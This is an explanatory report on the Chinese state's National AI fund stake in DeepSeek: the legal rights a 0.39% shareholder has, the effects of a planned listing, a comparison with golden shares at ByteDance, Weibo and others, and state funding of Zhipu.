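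Some of these investors may gain influence through business instead. China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud services and have many corporate customers. CITIC Securities is preparing DeepSeek's stock-market listing, which an insider confirmed to the newspaper that 郑 cites. That work requires detailed access to the company's accounts, which an investor with a small non-voting stake might never get.

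As in the first round, more state money was invested through private funds. Three Zhejiang provincial funds committed 1.5 billion yuan to the vehicle that Monolith raised for the second round, according to *梁文锋攒了一个老乡局* (韦, 2026). One Zhejiang fund had committed about 200 million yuan for the first round. 韦 cautions that backers of the newer vehicle committed money without a fixed list of investments, so some of the 1.5 billion may go elsewhere. 证券时报 also traced first-round money to several large state banks, which invested through the National Green Development Fund. WireScreen's August figure of 0.28% for all state ownership was therefore too low, though WireScreen correctly identified the National AI fund as the only outside investor with a vote.

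### DeepSeek's directors

A board seat would be far more useful to the fund than 0.39% of the votes, since a director sees internal papers and takes part in decisions before they reach the shareholders. In January 2025, however, DeepSeek had no board. Exovera lists Pei Tian as general manager and executive director, a role in which one person does the work of a board. The supervisor, who checks on the management, was Wang Miaojun, High-Flyer's head of compliance. The National AI fund was two weeks old at the time and had no connection with either appointment.

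The fund probably had no director or supervisor at DeepSeek by late November 2026, though there is less evidence for the period after it invested. Pei was still the legal representative, the person who acts in the company's name, in August 2026, according to 东方财富网's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026), and again in late November. IT之家 lists new lines of business, investors and articles of association among the changes DeepSeek registered on 24 November, but doesn't mention directors or supervisors. News coverage of the July and November capital increases doesn't name a new director either. Reporters were mainly looking for investors and could have missed one, but a state fund's appointee at China's best-known AI company would have been news.

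A listing could change this. A listed company needs a full board, and the fund may already have a contractual right to nominate a member once that board is formed.

### What the entry leaves out

According to WireScreen, control of a company can differ from its registered ownership because of voting arrangements, board seats or nominees, who hold shares on behalf of someone else. WireScreen's own data probably include an example. They attribute 1.7% and 1.0% of DeepSeek to Pony Ma and Xu Chenye, two of Tencent's founders. The combined 2.7% is close to the 2.85% that Tencent bought for 10 billion yuan in the first round, so the two men are more likely to be the registered owners of Tencent's investment vehicles than investors in their own right.

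The main uncertainty about the National AI fund is still what the unpublished articles and shareholder agreement contain. Either could give the fund extra votes or a veto without changing the percentages on the register.

The register also cannot yet show whether the fund is exempt from the lock-up, because an exempt shareholder looks the same as any other until it sells. If the fund's stake shrinks before the summer of 2031 without DeepSeek issuing new shares, that would be the first official evidence of the exemption.

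## What Chinese law gives a shareholder of this size

DeepSeek's articles of association and shareholder agreement are private, but Chinese law gives every shareholder certain rights by default. The National AI fund's rights come from the revised *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). The rights of investors in DeepSeek's holding platforms come from the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Partnerships* (2006), usually called the Partnership Enterprise Law.

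DeepSeek's operating company is a limited liability company, which can have no more than 50 shareholders. Its full Chinese name ends in 有限公司, the label that Article 7 of the Company Law requires. To list on a stock exchange, it would have to become a joint-stock company, in which small shareholders have weaker rights.

The Company Law gives the fund no extra rights for belonging to the state. The chapter that gives the Communist Party a leading role in "state-invested companies" covers only companies that the state wholly owns or controls, under Article 168, so a 0.39% stake doesn't bring DeepSeek under it. Article 18 provides for a Party organization in companies generally, so it applied to DeepSeek before the fund invested.

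### How shareholders vote

Under Article 65, shareholders vote in proportion to their capital contributions unless the articles of association provide otherwise. Article 66 requires more than half of the votes for ordinary decisions, such as electing directors or approving a dividend. It requires at least two thirds to change the articles of association, raise or reduce the registered capital, merge, split up or dissolve the company, or change its legal form. Both thresholds apply to all the votes in the company, not only those cast at the meeting.

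Anyone with more than a third of the votes can therefore block the biggest decisions, which is why DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* described Liang's 34% in April as a veto. He still has a veto, counting the holding platforms' votes.

The fund would need about 85 times its present stake to block a two-thirds decision by itself. If Ningbo Cheng'en voted against Liang, the fund could decide ordinary votes but not two-thirds votes. Each side would have about half of the votes, and neither could reach two thirds even with the fund's help.

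The fund's vote could be decisive on one question, which is whether DeepSeek guarantees a debt of Liang's. Article 15 requires the shareholders to approve such a guarantee and bars Liang and any shareholder he controls from voting on it. Liang very probably controls every shareholder except the fund, so the fund would be the only one left to vote. But the rule covers only guarantees, and there is no report that DeepSeek has ever given Liang one.

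### Access to information

The fund's most useful statutory right is to see company papers. Under Article 57, any shareholder may read and copy the articles of association, the shareholder register, the minutes of shareholders' meetings, board resolutions and the financial reports. The fund can therefore read DeepSeek's articles, which outsiders don't have.

The fund may also ask to see the accounting books and the vouchers behind them, such as invoices, and may send accountants or lawyers to inspect them. It must state its purpose in writing. DeepSeek can refuse if it has good reason to suspect an improper purpose that might harm the company. It must explain the refusal within 15 days, and the fund can then sue. The right also covers the books and vouchers of DeepSeek's wholly owned subsidiaries.

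From these papers, the fund could probably work out what DeepSeek spends on chips and which companies supply them. The papers it can inspect do not include model weights, training data or research plans. A company's articles can depart from the legal rules on voting and on selling shares, but Article 57 contains no such exception, so DeepSeek would find it harder to use its articles to remove the right to inspect these papers.

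An investor in a holding platform has similar rights, but over the platform's accounts rather than DeepSeek's. Article 68 of the Partnership Enterprise Law lets a limited partner obtain the partnership's audited statements and, where its own interests are involved, consult the partnership's books. Hangzhou Chengyan, the second-round platform, only holds DeepSeek shares, so its books may contain little about DeepSeek's business. The platform has the right to inspect DeepSeek's own papers, and Liang's consulting company, Hangzhou Chengce, runs the platform.

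This probably explains why the commercial investors wanted the deal to include priority access to financial information, a term the fund needed less.

### Meetings and lawsuits

The fund can attend shareholders' meetings and, under Article 64, must get 15 days' notice unless the articles of association or an agreement among all the shareholders set a different period. It can't call a meeting, because that takes a tenth of the votes. But DeepSeek can skip a meeting only if every shareholder signs the decision, so the fund can force one by refusing to sign, which would delay Liang by about two weeks.

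If DeepSeek broke the rules on notice or voting, or passed a resolution that violated its articles of association, the fund could ask a court within 60 days to cancel the resolution. Article 26 makes an exception for minor procedural defects that had no real effect on the outcome. If the challenge succeeded, Liang could usually hold a proper meeting and pass the same resolution again, because he has more than 99% of the votes.

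The fund could also sue on DeepSeek's behalf. Under Article 189 of the Company Law, any shareholder of a limited liability company can do this if directors or senior managers cause the company a loss by breaking the law or the articles. It must first ask the supervisors to sue. If they refuse or do nothing for 30 days, or if the matter is too urgent to wait, the shareholder can sue in its own name for the company's benefit. DeepSeek's supervisor in January 2025 was High-Flyer's head of compliance, so the fund could not count on the supervisor agreeing quickly.

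Liang is not DeepSeek's registered executive director, but he may still have a director's duties of loyalty and care, because Article 180 extends them to a controlling shareholder who in fact runs the company's affairs. The fund would have difficulty finding a breach. A shareholder may object to releasing a model for free or putting research before revenue, but these are business decisions and not obviously breaches of duty.

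Limited partners may be able to bring such cases indirectly. Article 68 of the Partnership Enterprise Law allows a limited partner to sue in its own name for the partnership's benefit if the managing partner neglects to use the partnership's rights. An investor in Chengyan could try to argue that Chengce should have challenged DeepSeek. Unlike the fund, the investor would first have to show that Chengce had been neglectful.

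### Buying, selling and keeping a share

Article 227 gives each shareholder of a limited liability company the right to subscribe first to new capital, on equal terms and in proportion to what it has already paid in. For example, the fund held 0.279% of DeepSeek just before the second round, in which DeepSeek issued 3,471,211 yuan of new registered capital.

0.279% × 3,471,211 yuan ≈ 9,700 yuan

The fund subscribed 32,237 yuan, more than three times what its statutory right covered, assuming all the owners had paid in their recorded capital. To buy the rest, it needed the other shareholders, all of whom Liang almost certainly controlled, to give up part of their own claims. The second purchase therefore depended on another favor or bargain, as well as on the fund's right to protect its percentage.

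The fund is reportedly exempt from the lock-up, but the law still limits how it can sell its shares. Under Article 84, a shareholder that wants to sell to an outsider must tell the other shareholders the price and terms, and they have 30 days to buy the stake on the same terms. Liang could therefore buy the fund's shares himself to keep them from an outsider. DeepSeek's articles of association can change this rule and could restrict sales further.

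The same rule helps the fund when someone else sells. If Liang agreed to sell 1% of DeepSeek directly to a foreign company, the fund could match the price, about 6 billion yuan at the second-round valuation, and keep the buyer out. But Liang could easily get around this if DeepSeek issued new shares to the buyer, or if the buyer joined one of the platforms, where it would acquire a partnership interest instead of DeepSeek shares.

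The fund could also demand that DeepSeek buy it out at a reasonable price if the fund voted against a merger, a division or the sale of DeepSeek's main assets. Article 89 gives the same right to a shareholder that opposes the company's dividend decision after five consecutive profitable years without a payout, though a company that spends heavily on research may not be profitable for that long. Since the 2023 revision, shareholders can also demand a buyout if a controlling shareholder abuses its rights and seriously harms the company or the other shareholders, as 刘, 朱 and colleagues (2023) note in *从争议解决视角解读《中华人民共和国公司法》2023 年修订要点*, a guide for the law firm Han Kun.

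A few changes need every shareholder's consent, so even the smallest holder can veto them. Under Articles 210 and 224, DeepSeek needs the fund's agreement to divide its profits out of proportion to paid-in capital or to reduce some owners' capital more than others'. These rules protect the fund's money but don't cover what DeepSeek builds, whom it hires or where it buys chips. The shareholder agreement may already include the fund's consent to some changes.

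| Default right | National AI fund, as a direct shareholder | Investor in a holding platform |
|---|---|---|
| Vote at DeepSeek's meetings | Yes, about 0.39% | No, the general partner votes |
| Inspect papers | DeepSeek's | The platform's |
| Challenge a resolution or sue managers | Yes | Perhaps, if the general partner neglects to |
| First claim on DeepSeek's new capital | Yes, in proportion to its stake | No, the claim belongs to the platform |
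| Sell to an outsider | Other shareholders may buy first | 30 days' notice, subject to the partnership agreement |

By statute alone, a holder of 0.39% can learn a good deal about DeepSeek's finances, delay some decisions by a few weeks, and block a handful of changes that would treat it worse than other owners. Statute gives it no power to set or veto DeepSeek's strategy.

### Why limited partners rarely get a say

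Limited partners have some rights by default that are stronger than the fund's. Articles 31 and 60 of the Partnership Enterprise Law require every partner's consent before a partnership disposes of its property rights, which should include a platform's DeepSeek shares. Article 43 requires the same consent to admit a new partner. But a partnership agreement can remove both rights, and second-round investors had little room to negotiate.

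Replacing the general partner would be even harder. Partners can expel another partner for causes such as gross negligence that leads to losses, but Article 49 requires all the others to agree, which in Chengyan would mean all 31 investors.

A limited partner that tries to do more takes a legal risk. 尤杨 and 赵之涵, lawyers at Han Kun, write in *私募基金有限合伙人的权责边界在哪？* that limited partners often can't protect themselves if they keep to their role, but may become liable to the partnership or to outsiders if they step in. The Shanghai Financial Court found that more than two thirds of the private-fund cases in the city's courts between 2016 and 2021 were disputes inside the funds.

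Partners can still agree to share power. 李文's *从司法案例看有限合伙人参与合伙事务的边界*, a commentary for the law firm Guantao, describes a case in which a Gansu court upheld a unanimous decision to let a limited partner manage the partnership's property. The court reasoned that the ban on management by limited partners does not automatically void such a decision. 李文 says state-owned limited partners often want some involvement for internal risk control. In principle, the National AI fund could have joined a platform and negotiated for influence there, but it would have needed Liang's agreement. A direct stake gave it a vote without such an agreement.

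### How a small shareholder can get more

Small investors routinely ask for powers that their votes alone wouldn't give them. The best known is a veto over specified decisions, which for a state fund might include selling core technology, moving the company abroad or admitting foreign shareholders. The parties can write the veto into the articles of association or a private shareholder agreement. If DeepSeek passed a resolution that broke a veto in its articles, the fund could ask a court to cancel the resolution under Article 26. That article doesn't mention breaches of a private agreement, so the fund might only be able to sue under the contract.

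Two thirds of the votes are enough to change the articles, so Liang could agree to put a veto in them and later delete it. A careful investor would therefore insist that any change to the veto clause require the investor's own consent.

A board seat can be worth more than a veto because each director has one vote. On a board of three, a state nominee would have a third of the votes, although the fund holds less than half a percent of the shares. Under Article 67, the board decides business plans and investments and appoints the manager. But shareholders elect and remove directors by majority, so the fund would need Liang to promise to vote for its nominee and not to remove that person. DeepSeek would also need a board. Article 75 lets a company with few shareholders have a single director instead, and DeepSeek has only five shareholders on its register because the others hold their stakes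 through the platforms.

Some investors settle for an observer, who attends board meetings without a vote. The Company Law doesn't define this role, so the observer's rights depend on the contract. A supervisor has firmer rights, because Articles 78 and 79 allow supervisors to examine the company's finances, question the board's proposals and, if something looks wrong, hire accountants at the company's expense. Supervisor might be the best post to ask for if a fund mainly wanted to know what DeepSeek was doing.

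The parties can also agree on rules for selling shares. The fund might want a right to approve any sale by Liang, or to sell alongside him on the same terms.

There is no documentary evidence or reliable report that the National AI fund has any of these rights. The company register would not show them. Article 32 makes public the names of shareholders, the registered capital and a few other items. DeepSeek has to submit amended articles to the registrar under Article 35, but the law does not require the registrar to publish them. The version that DeepSeek filed on 24 November could therefore contain a veto without any outsider knowing.

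### What a stock-market listing would change

DeepSeek may list soon. It plans to do so on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to a Reuters report relayed in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). By 9 September, CITIC Securities had begun due diligence on the company but had not yet signed a formal pre-listing tutoring agreement with it, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026).

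DeepSeek hired a chief financial officer, 严文韬, in late September. In November, Liu Xiaojie reported market rumors that the company would list in 2027. According to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*, the filing date depends on DeepSeek's accounts, which it was trying to finish by the end of December.

DeepSeek would first have to turn itself into a joint-stock company. That takes two thirds of the votes, so the fund could not stop it. Opposing the conversion would not entitle the fund to a buyout either. The fund would then lose several of its default rights.

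| Right | Limited liability company | Joint-stock company |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the accounting books | Any shareholder | 3% of the shares, held for 180 days |
| Sue managers on the company's behalf | Any shareholder | 1%, held for 180 days |
| Table a proposal for a shareholders' meeting | Left to the articles | 1% |
| Demand a shareholders' meeting | 10% of the votes | 10% of the shares |
| First claim on new shares | Any shareholder | None, unless the articles or a shareholders' resolution grant it |

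The fund would fall below every threshold in the right-hand column. At the second-round valuation, raising its stake to 1% would cost about 3.7 billion yuan, and raising it to 3% would cost about 16 billion, more than a quarter of the fund's capital. Selling new shares in the listing would reduce the stake further, to about 0.35% if the public bought a tenth of the enlarged company.

Shareholders may combine their stakes to reach these thresholds. Before the listing, the fund could combine only with shareholders that Liang controls. That could change if the platforms eventually transferred their DeepSeek shares to the partners. The fund and state-owned investors together have an economic interest of about 5%, enough to submit proposals and inspect the books but not to demand a meeting.

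The listing would also lock up the fund's shares for a time. Article 160 bars holders of shares issued before a public offering from transferring them in the first year of trading, and the securities regulator can set different rules for existing shareholders. If DeepSeek listed in mid-2027 and only the one-year rule applied, the fund could sell from mid-2028, about three years before the reported lock-up on first-round commercial investors expires. The fund would then have a public market for its shares and would no longer have to offer them to Liang first, unless the company's articles imposed that condition.

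The fund would need a new legal basis for any special rights. In a joint-stock company, shares of the same class carry equal rights, so a fund with ordinary shares could not have extra votes. Article 144 allows separate classes with more votes per share, but a company that has gone public can have such shares only if it issued them before the offering. Under Article 146, changes to the articles, new capital and mergers that might affect the rights of a class need the approval of two thirds of the votes cast by that class. If the fund held all the shares in a class, it could veto these measures.

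DeepSeek might find it simpler to end any special rights before applying to list, and listing rules might require it to. The fund would then be an ordinary small shareholder when DeepSeek listed. It would lose its right to inspect the books at about the time DeepSeek began publishing its accounts.

Outsiders would benefit mainly from the prospectus. Article 154 requires DeepSeek to attach its articles of association and describe each class of shares with its rights and obligations, and Article 140 requires listed companies to disclose their shareholders and the people who actually control them. Any special class of shares held by the fund would have to appear in the prospectus. A veto in the shareholder agreement might not appear, because the Company Law doesn't require DeepSeek to attach that agreement, and the parties could have canceled the veto before DeepSeek filed.

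## Small state stakes with special powers at ByteDance and other internet firms

Chinese state bodies have gained powers over several private internet companies by buying about 1% of a subsidiary. Such a stake is officially called a special management share, but the press usually calls it a golden share, the general term for a small government holding that carries a veto. Caixin Global's *With Golden Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook* (2026) reports that other governments increasingly use golden shares to influence cross-border takeovers. The National AI fund's stake in DeepSeek is also small and came on terms that other investors didn't get, but those two features alone don't make it a golden share.

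### From media reform to internet licensing

The Communist Party adopted the idea in its 2013 reform program, which calls for a trial of special management shares in important state-owned media companies (English text on the website of the USC US-China Institute). The shares were meant to let the state sell its majority stakes in such companies without losing all control, according to *China's New Way to Control Its Biggest Companies* (Wei, 2023), a Wall Street Journal article that draws on officials and government advisers. Regulators later used the same kind of shares to take stakes in companies that had always been private.

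Two sets of rules give these shares a thin legal basis. The 2016 rules on internet publishing, translated in Sabio's *Regulations on the Administration of Internet Publishing Services* (2016), mention publishers that adopt the special management share system and leave the details to the media regulator. Article 6 of the 2017 rules on internet news, in DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), requires the shares at news providers "meeting conditions", and leaves the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to define those conditions. Neither set of rules fixes the size of the stake, its price or its powers. The nearest thing to a standard is the media regulator's 2016 advice to state investors to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, described in The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba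 and Tencent units* (2023), a Financial Times report.

The state's bargaining power comes from licensing. A company needs a license to carry news online, including commentary on politics, the economy and foreign affairs, and must renew it every three years. Wei reports that in 2016 officials began discussing stakes in exchange for licenses, and that a company has little choice once a government body asks for a stake.

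The most prominent holder is the China Internet Investment Fund, which the Cyberspace Administration and the finance ministry set up in 2016 with a target size of 100 billion yuan, according to Yang and Goh (2021) of Reuters. It buys these stakes through small companies whose names start with "WangTou", short for internet investment. The fund has also invested in the AI companies SenseTime and CloudWalk and in a trucking app, but Yang and Goh mention no special powers in those investments, so the fund's presence among a company's shareholders does not prove that it holds a golden share.

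### The ByteDance stake

ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app, Douyin. On 30 April 2021 the company register recorded WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology as a new 1% shareholder in Beijing ByteDance Technology, a subsidiary that holds licenses for Douyin and the news app Toutiao. The South China Morning Post reported that a subsidiary of the China Internet Investment Fund owned 40% of WangTouZhongWen. A Beijing city fund and a company under the state broadcaster each owned 30%.

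WangTouZhongWen paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, for its 1% stake. According to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*, the subsidiary raised its registered capital from 10 million to 200 million yuan at the time. The state therefore paid face value.

Documents obtained by the Financial Times show that the stake let WangTouZhongWen nominate one of the subsidiary's three directors. WangTouZhongWen chose Wu Shugang, who had led the Cyberspace Administration's division for supervising online commentary. According to the documents, Wu had a say over strategy, investments, mergers and profit distribution, and a vote on the top three executives and their pay. The other two directors could outvote Wu on some of these matters.

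They could not do so on the choice of editor in chief, because the bylaws required the state director's approval to appoint or dismiss one. Under the 2017 rules, the editor in chief has overall responsibility for a provider's news content. Wu could also chair a content safety committee, or name its chair, and call a board meeting at any time. Wei adds, citing people close to the subsidiary, that the state's director can veto content on Douyin and other apps.

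The state did not get a share in TikTok or in ByteDance's parent company, which is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reports that ByteDance negotiated which part of the company the state would invest in, and sold a stake in the Chinese unit instead of the holding company that includes its foreign businesses. ByteDance has since relied on this distinction, telling the Financial Times that the unit had "no ownership, visibility or input into ByteDance's global operations". In 2022 it removed the word "ByteDance" from the unit's name. American politicians remained concerned. The Wire China's *Golden Grip* (2023) recounts that Representative Dan Crenshaw cited the golden share at a congressional hearing in March 2023, after TikTok's chief executive denied that the Communist Party controlled the app.

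Some evidence suggests that officials wanted more than control over Chinese content. People involved in policy discussions told Wei that the stake was partly meant to give the government a say over TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which Beijing did not want sold or transferred abroad. By 2023 the state's director came from the bureau that oversees data security and algorithms. But The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* cites a Reuters report that the two sides agreed on the stake in late 2019, before the Trump administration tried to force a sale of TikTok's US business in 2020. If so, that dispute can't have been the original reason for the stake, though it may have given officials a new use for it.

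This motive is the most relevant to DeepSeek, whose value also lies in its technology. A director of the Chinese unit has no formal authority over TikTok but could object if the unit tried to give up the algorithm. How much protection that offers depends on whether the unit has any rights to the algorithm, which is unclear from the published accounts.

### Weibo, Alibaba and Kuaishou

Weibo is a social network similar to X. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), WangTouTongDa (Beijing) Technology paid 10.7 million yuan in April 2020 for 1% of Beijing Weimeng Technology, the company that holds Weibo's main operating licenses. Yang and Goh identify the buyer as a company owned by the China Internet Investment Fund. The buyer may appoint one of Weimeng's three directors and veto certain content decisions and certain future financings. The report doesn't specify which financings the veto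 covers.

At Weimeng, as at DeepSeek, one party controls about 99% of the votes and a state investor keeps its own. China restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, so Weibo's foreign investors own shares in a Cayman Islands company that controls Weimeng by contract. Four employees hold 99% of Weimeng and have signed their votes over to a Weibo subsidiary. The state's company holds the other 1% and has kept its votes, and Weibo cannot force it to sell. Weibo says it still has effective control of Weimeng, which is plausible for most decisions. The state's power there comes almost entirely from the board seat and the vetoes rather than from its 1% of the votes.

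The price also suggests that the state was not seeking a financial return. It valued Weimeng at 1.07 billion yuan, or roughly $150 million. Weibo's revenue was $1.76 billion in 2025, 86% of which came through Weimeng and a sister company. The contracts pass substantially all the economic benefits of these two companies to Weibo as fees, so even a large share of Weimeng would be a poor way to profit from Weibo.

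A company under the China Internet Investment Fund bought 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, an Alibaba subsidiary, on 4 January 2023, though Inquirer Business' *China acquires 'golden shares' in two Alibaba units*, a Reuters report, dates the purchase to December 2022. Two people told the Financial Times that the aim was tighter control over content on Alibaba's video service, Youku, and its web browser. Daily Maverick's *Alibaba, Tencent fall on report Beijing taking golden shares* (2023) cites company records showing that a new director joined on 4 January. The director has the same name as a Cyberspace Administration official, Zhou Mo. The price is unknown, as is whether the stake carries a veto, and Alibaba did not respond to requests for comment.

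Beijing Radio and Television Station, a state broadcaster, took 1% of the main onshore company of Kuaishou, a short-video firm, in 2022. The Irish Times does not mention a price, board seat or veto, and Kuaishou declined to comment. The stake is called a golden share because of its size, its holder and the company's line of business, but it is a weak precedent because no one has documented its powers.

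| Company in which the state bought | Stake | Price | Board seat | Veto | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing ByteDance Technology, 2021 | 1% | 2 million yuan | One of three | Editor in chief, and reportedly content | Company documents seen by the Financial Times |
| Beijing Weimeng Technology (Weibo), 2020 | 1% | 10.7 million yuan | One of three | Some content decisions and financings | Weibo's annual report |
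| Guangzhou Lujiao (Alibaba), 2022 or 2023 | 1% | Not reported | Probably one | Not reported | Company register, anonymous sources |
| Kuaishou's main onshore company, 2022 | 1% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Press report |
| DeepSeek's operating company, 2026 | 0.39% | About 2 billion yuan | None known | None known | Company register, anonymous sources |

### How the state has used these powers

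The published accounts describe state directors' powers but rarely how they have used them. None identifies a post, an appointment or an investment that a state director blocked. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, also described powers rather than specific uses of them when she told Global Finance, in *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, that the stakes in ByteDance and Weibo's parent, Sina, had enabled the government to appoint directors, veto important decisions and intervene more directly in content.

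A veto can have an effect even if it is never used, because managers may avoid proposals that they expect the director to reject. It would also be hard to separate the director's influence from the regulator's, because the 2017 rules already require news providers to remove prohibited content and the Cyberspace Administration can punish those that don't. A board seat probably gives officials earlier warning and a say in decisions that content rules don't cover, such as executive pay.

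Companies have generally played down the stakes. Someone close to Tencent told Wei that a planned government investment in one of its subsidiaries wouldn't affect its global business. But Tencent was pushing for an entity from its home city of Shenzhen to hold the stake instead of the Beijing-based fund, and executives at the video site Bilibili wanted one from Shanghai. This suggests they didn't see the stakes as a formality.

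### Is the DeepSeek stake a golden share?

The main argument for counting the state's DeepSeek stake as one with special powers is that the National AI fund got terms no other outside investor could get, in exchange for money DeepSeek did not need. The ByteDance case also suggests that officials will use a small stake to keep valuable technology in China, and DeepSeek's models are an obvious candidate. Any special right would cover more of the business at DeepSeek than at ByteDance, because the fund holds shares in DeepSeek's main operating company. DeepSeek therefore could not argue, as ByteDance does, that the state's stake is confined to a licensed domestic subsidiary.

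In other respects the stake looks like an investment. The National AI fund paid nearly 2 billion yuan for 0.39% of DeepSeek in the first round, at the same price as commercial investors. At face value, the price used in the ByteDance deal, 1% would have cost about 200,000 yuan. The fund's stake also stayed well below the customary 1% after it bought more shares in the second round.

The China Internet Investment Fund belongs to the regulator that licenses online news, whereas the National AI fund exists to finance the AI industry and has no licensing power over DeepSeek. A request from the National AI fund therefore doesn't carry the same direct threat to a company's license. The two funds are not entirely separate, because the finance ministry co-founded the China Internet Investment Fund and indirectly backs the National AI fund.

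No rule clearly requires DeepSeek to have a special management share. The 2017 rules cover news supplied through apps, among other channels, but they predate AI chatbots and don't mention them. Regulators could argue that a chatbot that answers questions about current events is a news service. There is no report that they have done so with DeepSeek, or that they made a license conditional on the fund's investment.

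The state has no documented power at DeepSeek beyond that of an ordinary shareholder. A vote and the freedom to sell are normal for a direct shareholder. At ByteDance and Weibo, by contrast, the state obtained a director and a veto, which a 1% stake would not have given it on its own.

The absence of a board seat is better evidence that the state has no special powers at DeepSeek than the absence of a reported veto. State directors at ByteDance and Alibaba appeared in company records, and reporters found Wu's name within four months of the ByteDance stake's registration. The Financial Times described ByteDance's bylaws only in January 2023, about 21 months after the registration, and the National AI fund has been on DeepSeek's register for less than five months. A veto in DeepSeek's unpublished documents would make the stake a golden share whatever its size. Until there is evidence of one,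 the stake is better described as an ordinary shareholding that the state obtained on privileged terms.

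## State money in other Chinese model developers

The National AI fund got better terms than DeepSeek's other outside investors, but other Chinese AI companies routinely let state-owned investors hold shares directly and vote them. At Zhipu, the model developer with the fullest public records, government-run funds had about 12% of the votes just before its stock-market listing, about thirty times the National AI fund's share at DeepSeek. DeepSeek is unusual because its partnership structure lets its founder vote on behalf of the other investors.

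Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and StepFun are the closest comparisons to DeepSeek, because all four are young companies that build their own large language models. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which required them to publish prospectuses describing their shareholders. Information about who owns Moonshot and StepFun comes mainly from changes in the company register and press reports.

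### Zhipu's shareholders before its listing

A team with roots at Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in 2019. Zhipu raised about 8.4 billion yuan before it listed, and its prospectus of 30 December 2025 identifies who controls its larger investors. Most of these investors are limited partnerships, so the body that supplies the money may not be the one that votes. In the table, a fund is state-run if a government body controls its general partner, and state-financed if government bodies supply most of its money but a private general partner casts the votes.

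| Fund | Government behind it | Type | Stake in Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhongguancun Science City | Haidian district, Beijing | State-run | 2.05% |
| Zhuhai Huafa | Zhuhai | State-run | 2.05% |
| Dachen Chuanghong | Hunan province | State-run | 2.04% |
| Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund | Beijing | State-run | 1.98% |
| Hangzhou Chengtou Industrial Fund | Hangzhou | State-run | 1.44% |
| Daxing Industrial Fund | Daxing district, Beijing | State-run | 1.23% |
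| High-tech Orinno | Chengdu | State-run | 1.23% |
| Haihe Fuxin Youda | Wuqing district, Tianjin | State-financed | 3.90% |
| Zhihui Linghang | Pudong district, Shanghai | State-financed | 2.05% |
| Social Security Zhongguancun Innovation Fund | National Social Security Fund Council | State-financed | 1.66% |
| Junlian Jinfan | Xiamen | State-financed | 0.44% |

The state-run funds held 12.0% of Zhipu and the state-financed funds held 8.0%, so the state managed or mostly financed funds that owned about a fifth of the company. The table simplifies two entries. The Beijing fund has a second general partner, controlled by the venture capital firm Qiming, and Dachen Chuanghong has a state-controlled manager but 49 other backers. The table probably omits some smaller state funds, because the prospectus concentrates on investors with at least 1%.

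Almost all of this money comes from local governments. The only central investor is the social security council, which invests the national pension reserve. The prospectus describes the investors as independent of one another except where it discloses a link, and there is no sign that the city and district governments vote as a group. By contrast, the only state shareholder on DeepSeek's register belongs to the central government's investment system.

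Local governments may be investing in Zhipu to bring spending to their areas rather than to influence its models. In October 2024 Zhipu set up a Tianjin subsidiary with 950 million yuan of registered capital. Two months later it completed a funding round that included exactly 950 million yuan from Haihe Fuxin Youda, which gets two thirds of its money from a Tianjin district. The matching sums suggest that the district wanted its money spent nearby. Zhipu also has subsidiaries in Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai, whose governments are all in the table.

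Zhipu needed state money much more than DeepSeek did. Its last funding round before its listing raised 4.38 billion yuan, about half of it from state-run funds and more than 80% from state-run and state-financed funds combined. But the state-run funds paid the same price as private investors in the same part of the round, about 605 yuan a share before a later share split. The National AI fund also paid the ordinary price at DeepSeek.

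Announced sums can be a poor guide to stakes. DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* (2025) reported in July 2025 that two state investors, Pudong Venture Capital Group and Zhangjiang Group, were investing 1 billion yuan in Zhipu. Zhipu's prospectus shows 500 million yuan from Zhihui Linghang, a fund financed by Pudong's state-asset regulator and a Zhangjiang subsidiary. The rest may have come later or gone to another company in Zhipu's group.

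### Special rights that ended on listing

Zhipu's investors had many of the contractual powers that nobody has documented at DeepSeek. They could nominate directors, obtain information, invest in later rounds, buy shares that other shareholders were selling, and sell alongside those shareholders. They also had protection against later rounds at a lower price, a prior claim on the assets if Zhipu failed, and a right to make the company buy back their shares. The prospectus calls these rights customary and attributes them to the pre-listing investors as a group, so the state-run funds probably had them as investors, not because they belonged to the state. Individual funds may not have had every right.

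Funds managed by Legend Capital, a private venture capital firm, held 6.73% of Zhipu, and the firm used its right to nominate a director to choose Li Jiaqing. Nearly a third of that stake belonged to the social security fund and Junlian Jinfan, which get most of their money from the state. Public money therefore increased the stake that Legend Capital controlled.

The investors also approved the annual budget under which Zhipu spent the money it raised. This gave them more practical influence than a small vote, since a model developer's budget largely determines how much computing power it can buy. The prospectus mentions the approval only briefly, and it is unclear whether one investor could have blocked a budget that the others accepted.

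The buy-back right put pressure on Zhipu to list. Zhipu recorded the money it might have to repay as a debt to its investors, and the growth of that debt accounted for 469 million yuan of its 2.96 billion yuan loss in 2024. In June 2025 the investors agreed to give up the right just before Zhipu applied to list. They would have regained it if Zhipu had withdrawn the application, the authorities had rejected it, or the company had failed to list within 12 months.

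Zhipu listed on 8 January 2026, about six months after applying, so the right did not revive. All the other special rights ended automatically just before trading began, to comply with the Hong Kong exchange's guide for new applicants. The state-run funds kept their shares and votes but lost any contractual right to nominate directors.

A listing in Shanghai would follow different rules, so DeepSeek's investors might not lose their rights in the same way. But Zhipu's case shows that outsiders may learn of veto rights only when they are about to expire, so the lack of a reported veto at DeepSeek is weak evidence that none exists.

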